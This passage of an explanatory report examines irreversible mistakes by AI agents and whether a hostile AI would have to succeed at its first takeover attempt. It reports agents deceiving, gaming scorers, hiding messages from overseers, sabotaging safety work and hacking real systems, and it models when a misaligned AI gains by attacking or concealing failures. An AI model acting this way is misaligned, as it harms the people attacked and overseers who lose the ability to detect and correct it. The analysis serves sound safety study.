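Learning the rule keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking the mentor in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of decisions T grows, the share on which the agent asks for help approaches zero. So does the agent's extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run compared with the mentor. A shrinking average risk per decision would not be enough, because the total risk could still grow.

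Avoiding catastrophe isn't the same as doing a job well, because an agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to reward in environments with traps and no resets. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its need for help fades. Both the regret and the number of questions are at most of the order of

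T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions it takes to describe a situation. This is good news for small n only. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, an agent that makes a million decisions would ask on 3% of them if n = 1, on 53% if n = 10 and on 93% if n = 100. To bring the share down to 10% with n = 10, it would have to make 10^22 decisions.

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it gives little protection if the mentor is unsafe. The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

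An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Over time it does this less often, and its expected reward becomes at least as good as the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of its steps and collected more reward than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while in control if it draws a wrong conclusion from what it has learned.

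People can also help after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), simulated robots learned to detect and avoid states they couldn't leave by themselves, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. A robot that got into such a state asked for help. The method needed less practice and fewer interventions than earlier ones. But it only works if a person can put the object back, so these states are irreversible only for the robot.

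### The value of waiting

Economists have asked when it is better to delay a permanent decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone could permanently develop now or later. If people will learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value because they can still choose to develop it later. A simple comparison of expected benefits leaves this value out. The extra value exists even for someone who cares only about the average result. It is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

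A small trial is a way of buying such information. Suppose a commitment gains 10 or loses 8 with equal chance. Acting now is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average. The agent can instead pay 0.5 for a trial that is right with probability q, and commit only if the result is good. The expected result is then

0.5 · q · 10 − 0.5 · (1 − q) · 8 − 0.5 = 9q − 4.5

| Before deciding | Chance of suffering the loss of 8 | Expected result |
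|---|---|---|
| No trial, commit at once | 50% | 1.0 |
| Trial that is right 60% of the time | 20% | 0.9 |
| Trial that is right 80% of the time | 10% | 2.7 |
| Trial that is always right | 0% | 4.5 |

The value of the trial depends on how well it predicts the large action. Below an accuracy of about 61%, the trial isn't worth running, although an agent that particularly wants to avoid the loss might still run it. Even perfect information would raise the expected result only from 1 to 5, so no trial can be worth more than 4. Similarly, *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that for an all-or-nothing choice, the value of keeping the option open can't exceed the value of the information.

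A trial has to be much more accurate when the possible loss is much larger. Suppose the bad outcome is a loss of 1,000 instead of 8. The agent gets 0 by doing nothing, and running the trial beats that only if the trial is right more than 99.1% of the time. Small trials are therefore least able to justify a commitment when a mistake would do the most damage, though they can still give good reasons against it.

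Repeating the trial can help. If three trials are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each trial reduces the result by 0.5, the third is worth running only when the first two disagree. Following that rule raises the expected result from 2.7 with one trial to about 2.9. But if the small action differs from the large one in some fixed way, every repetition gives the same wrong answer.

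A bank customer who sends $1 before sending $10,000 learns whether the account number works. The customer can then predict very well whether the larger payment will arrive, but has learned little about whether the recipient is honest. Sending an offer to 100 randomly chosen customers is a better trial, because the other 9,900 will probably react similarly. This works less well if the first 100 post the offer online and the others read it there before receiving their own.

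The calculation also assumes that the agent knows q. The agent can estimate q only from cases where someone took both the small action and the large one. Companies have many such cases for marketing emails. No such cases exist for a commitment that nobody has made before, so the agent has to guess how accurate the trial is.

### What applies to language-model agents

The impossibility results assume an agent that knows nothing, but a language model has read a great deal about which actions are permanent and can usually recognize them before trying them. This makes the two-door problem much less serious for ordinary tasks. The problem still applies to a company's own undocumented software, where two buttons may look equally harmless.

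The theorem about curiosity applies even less directly to language-model agents, because nobody requires them to find the best behaviour in every computable environment. An agent filing an expense claim has no reason to try every button. These agents usually do most of their exploring during training, in sandboxes that can be reset. After training, the model's parameters usually stay fixed, so what an agent learns from a small trial lasts only as long as its transcript or notes.

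A safe starting point is easy to find for most jobs. SafeMDP can start from a single state with an action that leads back to it, and an agent that reads files or waits for instructions is in roughly that position. Many of the tools agents can connect to are read-only. But SafeMDP also requires the agent to know where every other action leads. An agent rarely knows this, and it usually sees only part of a website or a company's systems.

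The similarity assumption is probably the weakest. On Mars, the ground one metre away is usually about as high as the ground here, but in software, one wrong character in a folder's name can make a command delete something else. When Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club site, the command would have been reasonable if its list of resources had been up to date. Plaut and colleagues point out that a good description of the situation would treat two such cases as very different. But the agent would still have had to notice that its list was old, which it failed to do.

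The same case shows why an agent may fail to ask for help. The agent thought it was deleting duplicates, so the situation looked familiar and it saw no reason to ask. Mentors are available in many workplaces, but their time is limited. The bounds on the number of questions would be impractically high for an agent that had to learn everything from its mentor, because describing its situations would take far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of data could greatly reduce the number of questions. A language model's training data looks like a very large set of this kind, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for a language model.

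Language-model agents also have an advantage that the theory of a single learner leaves out, which is that many copies of the same agent work for different customers. When a mistake is permanent for one customer, the developer can learn from it and protect the rest. Replit's plan to separate development databases from live ones is an example. For the developer, each customer is a bit like a new episode, although the customers suffer the harm from the failed ones. This kind of learning works for accidents that some customers survive and report, but not for a first mistake that affects everyone at once.

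## Would a dangerous autonomous agent have to succeed at its first attempt?

If an AI agent tried to seize power from people, neither side could easily undo the result. People might never get another chance to stop an agent that succeeded, but they might delete one that failed and guard against the next. The last step of the sceptical argument about AI agents is that such an agent would have to succeed at its first attempt, and agents aren't reliable enough to do so. Whether this is right depends mostly on what happens after a failed attempt.

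### Why early attempts would probably fail

*The bullseye framework*, which draws together a series of posts by the computational physicist behind the band-gap example, argues that the first attempts to take over would fail. An agent needs only moderate skill to escape its developer's control and start on a plan to take over, but to complete the plan it would have to overcome every government, army and security team that noticed. If AI improves gradually, developers will therefore build many agents that can try and fail before they build one that can succeed.

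Those agents would also have uneven abilities. Developers fix the flaws that interfere with an agent's work but miss many others, because nobody tests a factory-management agent on geopolitics. The physicist gives the human example of the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose belief in conspiracy theories did not harm his chess.

The agent would have to gamble on some steps. The physicist compares these steps to a backflip, which hardly anyone could land on the first try after only reading manuals. An agent can learn programming from millions of examples, but no such collection exists for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. If a plan contained ten such steps and the agent had an 80% chance at each, it would have about an 11% chance of completing all ten.

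A failure would also make the next attempt harder. Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a failed attack or a smaller incident that alerts people to the danger. After one, governments and companies might watch AI systems more closely, improve their security, spend more on safety research or ban some systems. The physicist thinks people will win if these measures raise the difficulty of a takeover faster than AI improves.

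Commenters have questioned how unfamiliar the steps of a takeover would be. Companies want agents that can plan strategy, do engineering, protect computer networks and run large organisations, so developers may train them in much of what a takeover requires. Others doubt that the period of failed attempts would last long, since programs for the board game Go went from beating good players to beating the best within months. The physicist answers that a Go program can play against itself at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars took far longer than expected because they had to cope with rare events on real roads. An agent also can't undo a failed takeover and start again, as a Go program can after each game.

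*The bullseye framework* assumes that AI with general human-level abilities is decades away. Recent progress suggests it will arrive sooner. If the length of the tasks that agents can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. Task length doesn't measure the ability to take over, but at that pace agents might go from failed takeover attempts to successful ones within a few years.

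### Would a capable agent wait?

An agent that knew its own weaknesses might not make a premature attempt. A commenter on one of the physicist's posts argued that a capable agent would know it couldn't do a backflip, so it would choose a plan that didn't require one or get someone to train it without revealing why. Being able to predict its own failures makes an ordinary agent safer, but it could also help a hostile agent avoid exposing itself.

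The physicist replied that a plan involving many unpredictable people can't avoid every gamble. Another commenter thought the disagreement was about how long the agent could wait, since with enough time it could keep improving until it no longer had to gamble.

Even if most agents were patient, the least patient might act too early. The physicist simulated 1,000 hostile AIs, each of which estimates how many years it must prepare to have a good chance of success. The correct figure is 10 years, and the estimates are spread around it with a standard deviation of 2 years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, usually after about four years. With only 10 AIs, the first attack usually comes after about seven and a half years, which is still too early.

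This result depends on the AIs making independent errors. If ten AIs are each equally likely to guess too low or too high, the chance that none of them attacks early is about 0.1%. But a thousand copies of one model would probably make similar estimates. If they all made the same estimate, the first attack would come early only half the time.

The physicist also found settings in which the first attack came on time. In one, the preparation time needed for a takeover fell from 100 years to one year over 50 years of new AI versions. The early AIs were still preparing when the later, more accurate ones were ready.

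### Waiting while rivals multiply

Competition could make an agent less patient. In another post, the physicist assumes that hostile AIs have fixed goals that conflict, so only one can win in the end. For example, an AI that wants to turn the whole universe into paperclips can't share it with one that wants staplers. Let P(t) be the chance that an AI defeats humanity if it attacks at time t, and let N(t) be the number of AIs competing by then. If each has an equal chance in the final struggle, the AI's chance of getting what it wants is

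P(t) / N(t)

P grows as the AI gains knowledge and resources, but N grows too. The AI should wait while P is growing by a larger percentage than N, and attack when that stops.

Suppose an AI starts alone with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. Its chance doubles every year, while the number of AIs grows by 50% a year. After about six and a half years, its chance of defeating humanity reaches 100%, but about 15 AIs are competing, so its overall chance of winning is about 7%. Waiting longer would only add rivals. If a riskier plan offered a 50% chance of defeating humanity after three years, the AI should prefer it, because its overall chance would be about 15%.

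If the growth rates are the other way round, the overall chance of success falls from the start. The AI then does best by attacking immediately, even if it has only a 1% chance of succeeding. The physicist calls this the kamikaze scenario and expects it to produce a stream of failed attacks by weak AIs.

A commenter on *The bullseye framework* doubted that these warnings would help much. The commenter argued that an AI would attack at poor odds only if it expected stronger AIs soon. People would then have little time to use the warning if those AIs were hostile, and less need for it if they were safe. The physicist answers similar objections by arguing that an early failure changes which AIs people build next and how well they guard against them.

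### What if the goals don't conflict?

The model depends heavily on fixed, conflicting goals, and the physicist doubts that real AIs will have them. According to *The bullseye framework*, people aren't single-minded maximisers, and AIs may not be either. An AI that wants to make a reasonable number of paperclips in a reasonable time doesn't need to conquer anything. If it doesn't mind its developers changing its goals, it also has no reason to attack before they do. The model therefore shows what would follow from one theory of dangerous AI and isn't a forecast.

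AIs with conflicting goals might also compromise. A commenter suggested that an AI wanting red paperclips and one wanting blue paperclips could divide the universe in proportion to their strength. Another doubted that either could trust the other to keep the agreement. If AIs can make such agreements, some of the AIs counted in N are potential partners, and an AI has less reason to attack early.

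Later versions of a model might share its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an early AI that is misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with its developers' intentions, and that expects a stronger version to replace it. If the successor shares its goals, the early AI may lose little by leaving the takeover to it. Redwood Research thinks the successor is unlikely to share its goals if the early AI cares mainly about itself, or if each version's goals depend partly on chance.

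A weak AI may also have better options than attacking. In a story that opens Redwood Research's post, an AI called CoCo-Q judges that it has no realistic chance of taking over. It does most of its work properly, quietly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. Its successor, released nine months later, leads to a takeover. CoCo-Q gives people no warning, even though it is misaligned and will soon be obsolete.

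Redwood Research suggests offering such an AI a deal in which it reveals its aims and stops the sabotage, and the developer donates to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. An AI with less than a 1% chance of taking over might well prefer a modest but likely payment, but it would have to believe that people would pay. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon.

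An AI that expects people to shut it down has more reason to gamble. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can either confront people or carry on with a fixed risk of shutdown at each step. The paper assumes that confrontation always succeeds, but it is easy to add a chance of failure. Suppose that the AI loses everything if it fails, and that success removes the risk of shutdown. Let p be the risk of shutdown per step, and let γ be the value the AI places on a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. Ignoring other costs, the AI gains by confronting people only if its chance of success is above

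(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, the AI needs about a 50% chance of success to justify an attempt. If the risk is 10% per step, it needs only about 9%. The threat of shutdown could therefore lead the AI to make an attempt that will probably fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to try to shut it down.

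### One agent or many?

A takeover might not depend on one agent doing everything well. A researcher who studied the phrase "first critical try" distinguishes several situations in which AIs could disempower humanity:

- One AI could take over even if no other AI helped.
- Several AIs could take over by working together, and are able to coordinate.
- Many AIs could disempower people without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
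- Many AIs could do the same over a longer period, if people failed to correct the problem in time.

People can try to keep any single AI from becoming powerful enough to take over alone, for example by spreading power widely and strengthening defences. A joint takeover is harder to rule out, because the best defence against a powerful AI may be other powerful AIs. If one AI guards a network and another supervises the first, the owners are safe only if the two don't cooperate against them. Developers could limit communication between AIs, but several AIs might still seek power separately during the same crisis, such as a war.

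In a group, one AI can make up for another's weaknesses, but any member might also expose the group's plan. If each of ten members had an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. AIs that act separately have no common plan to expose. People might catch and correct many of them and still lose control if new cases came faster than they could deal with them, so no single attempt would have to succeed as a takeover.

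### Who has to get it right the first time?

In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, people have to succeed at their first attempt, because nobody could correct a fatal mistake in the first AI that would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. The physicist instead considers the first AI that tries, and argues that it has to succeed at its first attempt because people would stop it after a failure.

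Both views can be right. Suppose a weak AI attempts a takeover, and people catch it and delete every copy. That AI had only one chance. Years later, developers build an AI that could succeed. They have only one chance to make it safe, even if they learned from the earlier failure.

People have less room for failure than the AI does. They have to prevent every takeover, because a single successful one may be permanent. An AI that fails can try again unless people notice the attempt and respond well enough to prevent another.

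However, many ordinary actions could go wrong in a way that leaves no chance to learn from the mistake. The researcher who distinguished the kinds of takeover gives the example of a first sip from a bottle of water, which could in theory be poisoned. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Yudkowsky's version therefore also depends on the claim that the first critical attempt is likely to go wrong, while the physicist's version depends on the claim that an AI can rarely try again.

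### How likely is eventual success?

A simple model shows how much difference repeated attempts make. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability f it fails terminally, so the agent can never try again. Otherwise, the agent can repeat the attempt under the same conditions. If W is the chance of eventual success, then

W = s + (1 − s − f) · W

because the agent either succeeds now or, if it can try again, has the same chance as before. Solving for W gives

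W = s / (s + f)

The chance of eventual success depends only on how large s is compared with f. In the table, first-attempt reliability is always 1%.

| Chance of terminal failure per attempt | Chance of success within ten attempts | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 91% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

The agent has to succeed at its first attempt only in the last row, where every failure is terminal. In the top row it will probably succeed eventually, but it makes 91 attempts on average. That number matters a great deal if each attempt takes a year, but little if each takes an hour.

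Having more agents makes eventual success more likely if one agent's failure leaves the others free to continue. With s at 1% and f at 5%, the chance that at least one of ten independent agents eventually succeeds is 84%. If one terminal failure leads people to stop all ten, the combined chance falls to 17% when the agents take turns, the same as for a single agent, and to about 21% when all ten try at once in each round. The physicist's argument depends on people acting against every dangerous agent when they catch one.

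The model also depends on what counts as one agent. If people delete one copy while another copy with the same goals keeps running, the failure doesn't end the pursuit of those goals. The same is true if the developer replaces the agent with a new version that turns out to have the same goals.

### Learning on both sides

The model keeps s and f fixed, but both the agent and its opponents can learn from a failure. In the next table, s again starts at 1% and f at 5%, but one or both grow by a tenth of their current value after every failure the agent survives.

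| What grows after each failure | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17% |
| The chance of success | 38% |
| The chance of terminal failure | 9% |
| Both | 17% |

If an agent and the people trying to stop it improve at the same rate, the ratio between their abilities stays the same, and so does the result. An agent that learns from its failures therefore gains an advantage only if it learns faster than they do.

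The defenders may have more AIs on their side. In one of the physicist's scenarios, each hostile AI faces a thousand safe ones that are equally powerful, so making all of them more capable doesn't help the attacker. An agent may also learn little from a failure if it can't tell what went wrong. But defenders can learn only from the failures they know about.

### Failures that people miss or ignore

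A failure is usually terminal only if someone notices it and acts effectively. Let n be the chance that someone notices a failed attempt, and r the chance that the response then stops the agent for good. The chance of terminal failure is

f = (1 − s) · n · r

With s at 1%, n at 50% and r at 10%, f is about 5%, which gives the agent a 17% chance of eventual success. If people notice only one failure in ten, the agent's chance rises to 50%. If they notice half the failures but always respond effectively, it falls to 2%.

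AI systems sometimes hide what they have done. A commentary in Fortune (2026) mentions systems that deleted data they weren't supposed to touch, renamed files to mislead human testers and covered their tracks. People know about these cases because the concealment eventually failed, so we can't tell from them how often concealment works.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. It also warns that apparent success in making AI safe could make companies and governments complacent.

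EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* models a contest between AI systems that cooperate with people and systems that don't. People can correct only the misbehaviour they observe, while the uncooperative systems get better at hiding theirs. In the central estimate, about 25% of AI work ends up uncooperative, and small changes to the assumptions lead to a full takeover. EleutherAI says it is very uncertain about several important numbers, so the 25% is a rough guide at best.

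EleutherAI also recommends keeping old models and retesting them with newer tools. If the new tests keep finding misbehaviour that the old ones missed, n was lower than people thought. Seeing less misbehaviour is weaker evidence, because the systems may be behaving better or hiding more.

People may also notice a failure and do too little about it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that if AI systems tend to seek power in ways their developers don't want, people will probably see this first in weaker systems. Earlier warnings are more useful, because research and policy take time to change. The paper adds that if the technical problem is hard, even a lot of attention may not solve it.

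Before OpenAI's agents carried out a hack in July 2026, people had often dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and asks why this incident caught people's attention. According to *What happened*, an anonymous OpenAI insider said that related incidents had been happening for a while. If so, earlier warnings had not been enough to prevent this one.

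This time, more than 40 companies and other organisations formed an alliance to develop open security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that hype about the incident could lead regulators to the wrong fixes. A strong reaction raises r only if it makes later attempts harder.

An especially clumsy attack could even reassure people. The physicist accepts that this might happen once, but thinks people would understand the danger after several attacks, each stronger than the last. That seems likely if people can see the attacks and identify the systems behind them, but less likely if each attack looks like an ordinary software fault.

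### What coups suggest about first attempts

Coup plotters can't practise on the real government, yet about half of their attempts succeed. This is rough evidence against the claim that a secret plan will almost always fail if nobody can fully rehearse it. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its leader. In 227 of them (49.7%), the plotters seized power and held it for at least seven days.

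The figure probably overstates the chances of an average plot. *Coups and regimes* points out that plotters risk prison, exile or death if they fail, so they don't act without some assurance of success. Many weak plans therefore never become attempts. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them. They rejected 167 reported events because nobody had openly tried to seize power. If all of these had been real plots that failed, the success rate would fall to 36%.

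The rate also varies over time. Using another dataset, Pew Research Center (2017) reported that a quarter of the 24 coups attempted so far in the 2010s had succeeded, compared with well over half of those attempted between 1946 and 1969.

A coup is also much easier than taking over the world. The plotters already belong to the state, may command troops and need to control only one country. The success rate of coups is therefore a poor estimate of s for an AI, but it shows that a plan can work without a full rehearsal when the people carrying it out have enough power and relevant experience.

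The failed coups may be more informative. Coup plotters have strong reasons to wait for good odds, yet they fail about half the time. If hostile AIs were no better at judging their chances, their first attempt would be about as likely to fail as to succeed. This supports the physicist's expectation of warning shots, but there would also be about an even chance of a takeover without one.

A failed coup often ends the plotters' careers without stopping others from attempting coups. The 457 attempts took place in 94 countries, an average of almost five per country. Similarly, deleting one hostile AI wouldn't stop another from trying unless people also changed how they build and guard AI systems. Turkey's government responded to a failed coup in July 2016 with a sweeping crackdown, which is closer to the response the physicist's argument depends on.

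Failed attempts can also have large consequences. Powell and Thyne note that most coups are bloodless, but that many attempts have sparked civil wars. They give the Soviet coup of August 1991 as an example of a failure, because the plotters removed President Gorbachev for only three days. The Soviet Union dissolved four months later.

*The bullseye framework* accepts that large amounts of death and destruction may come before AI is safe. An agent too unreliable to take over the world might still kill many people while trying. It might also succeed at something smaller, such as taking control of a company, which requires much less skill.

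In the model, the average number of failed attempts is

(1 − s) / (s + f)

With s at 1% and f at 5%, an agent fails 16.5 times on average before it either succeeds or has to stop. If each failure killed 1,000 people, the failures alone would kill an average of 16,500. If people always stopped the agent after its first failure, failures would kill an average of 990.

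## What have real attacks by AI agents shown about retries?

Nobody has caught an AI agent attempting a takeover, but agents have attacked real companies and people over the internet, where they could not reset and start over. In 2025, human hackers used an agent for espionage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI and a British government institute were testing carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. The records of these cases show how often the agents failed and what consequences the failures had for them.

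### Thirty targets instead of thirty attempts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by what Anthropic believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the work without human help. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

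Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work. The hackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But some of these errors are easy to catch. Trying a password on the target's own login page shows whether it works, and a wrong one usually results in just one failed login.

An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation it breaks into can use many targets in place of many attempts at one. Suppose each target gives a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success among 30 targets is

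1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

and the attacker can expect about three. It needs no resets, since a failure at a bank does nothing to the defences of a chemical company. It also doesn't need to know beforehand which targets are weak. An attacker who wants one particular company's secrets gains nothing from this and still has a 10% chance, unless it can try the same company again.

The 30 attacks shared one weakness, in that they all ran through Anthropic accounts. When Anthropic discovered the campaign, it banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. One discovery therefore interrupted the work on every target. This was a terminal failure for the accounts but probably not for the group, which could open new ones or switch to another developer's model.

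### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that they may not have caught all of its errors.

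The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but they shared a service for installing software and discovered that they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At first they often asked for help, but most later messages shared information and ideas, largely about ways to cheat. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the hardest 22%.

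Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything. They didn't rely on this method because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the strings would have earned full marks. But an agent could submit only once, and submitting ended its run, so it couldn't test whether the scorer would accept a string. Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer worked.

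About 700 agents joined the attack. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, a second agent repeated it and posted the method, and hundreds of others switched to the new project the same day. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and copied four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to several server clusters less than 13 hours after taking control of one of those parts.

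Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). These failures set the agents back little because they could try another approach almost immediately. The noise of thousands of failed attempts also hid the successful path, according to a Hugging Face explanation quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

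A Hugging Face employee told readers of the company's analysis that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud provider was a dry run, a request to simulate the command without carrying it out. An attacker can therefore sometimes use the system it is attacking to test a destructive command before running it for real.

### One agent's last action as another agent's experiment

The transcripts clearly show agents learning from failures that were permanent for one of them. Early on 9 July, some agents wanted to know whether they could force their sandboxes to restart. One volunteered to try a risky method and never came back. Within ten minutes, the others had concluded that the loss was permanent and posted a warning not to repeat the experiment.

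Later, coordinating agents recruited volunteers for such experiments. They looked for agents that had little to lose, either because their computing budget had almost run out or because they expected the scorer to reject them anyway. One message told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Some agents submitted their work early so that information about the scorer would reach the group after they had shut down. Several of these experiments failed on 10 July, but one on 11 July revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

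For a single agent, submitting was an irreversible action with an unknown result. For the group, it was a low-stakes trial.

The group didn't always learn well. Agents inferred patterns in the restarts from only a few examples, and one told the others to prepare for a wave of restarts that didn't come when it predicted. Individual agents could also refuse the risk. The agent that first suggested sending information back from the scorer prepared to try it. It then estimated that the experiment was more likely to spoil the agent's own result than to help, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

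### How long the attack went unnoticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. OpenAI's own account gives this sequence:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around 26 May.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the shared software service to send messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
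- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline. It resumed the tests two days later with a fresh copy.
- On 8 July, the agents built a new message board.
- On 19 July, another alert prompted an investigation. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July, and stopped the test.

Replacing the service with a fresh copy erased the old messages but not what the agents had learned. OpenAI notes that it had trained the main model while the earlier message board existed. Material useful to later agents can also survive. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the service and used them to regain administrator access.

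Hugging Face reacted faster. The agents first ran code on its servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the company locked them out on Monday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security warnings helped reveal the attack by linking separate signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

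By then, much of the attack had already stopped for another reason. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down unexpectedly, but they don't know what it was. The defenders therefore weren't solely responsible for ending the attack, and nobody knows how far it would have gone if those agents had kept running. OpenAI later stopped all use and training of the main model.

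### Retrying one step at a time

An intruder normally keeps the access it has gained while it tries the next step, so an unreliable agent can break into a network even though doing so takes many steps. The compounding-error argument, which implies that such an agent should almost never succeed, doesn't account for these retries. Suppose a break-in takes eight steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time. An agent with one attempt per step would complete all eight about once in 100 million tries. An agent that can repeat each step until it works always gets through eventually, after an average of 80 attempts in total.

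The defenders can change this by throwing the intruder out. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent locked out for good. At each step the s/(s + f) model applies, with s = 0.1 and f = 0.9d, and the agent has to pass eight such steps:

( 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9d) )^8

| Chance of a lockout after each failure | Chance of completing all eight steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 50% |
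| 10% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 million |

The agent is equally skilled in every row, and only the defenders' reactions vary. A modest improvement in those reactions makes a large difference. At Hugging Face the agents survived thousands of failures before the lockout, which suggests that the chance of lockout was well below 0.1% per failure. The model is too simple in one respect, because it ignores that warnings can add up. One failed attempt may look harmless while a thousand look like an attack, which is roughly how Hugging Face noticed the agents.

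### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models on two simulated networks. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all.

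The most serious actions came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left accounts and instructions online, which agents in later runs found and used.

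These attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. General monitoring of network traffic alerted them, since nobody was watching the test itself. AISI says that in several cases the attack came close to succeeding and that only human vigilance prevented it.

The repeated runs give some idea of how often a model behaves like this. One run with GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for two of the 19 actions, and the rest came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 35%. At the 21% rate, a tester who ran the model ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing such behaviour at least once. But the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt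 also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

It is also unclear how far the model realised it was dealing with real people. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves the question open, and the institute says its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. If the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, the 21% is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a real person.

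Other tests suggest that such behaviour is generally rare. Anthropic found four incidents, all in hacking tests by the same outside company, in which Claude reached the real internet after being told that it was in a simulation without a connection. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The conduct therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting, and a rate of 21% in one badly configured test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

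### Scoring a hacking test

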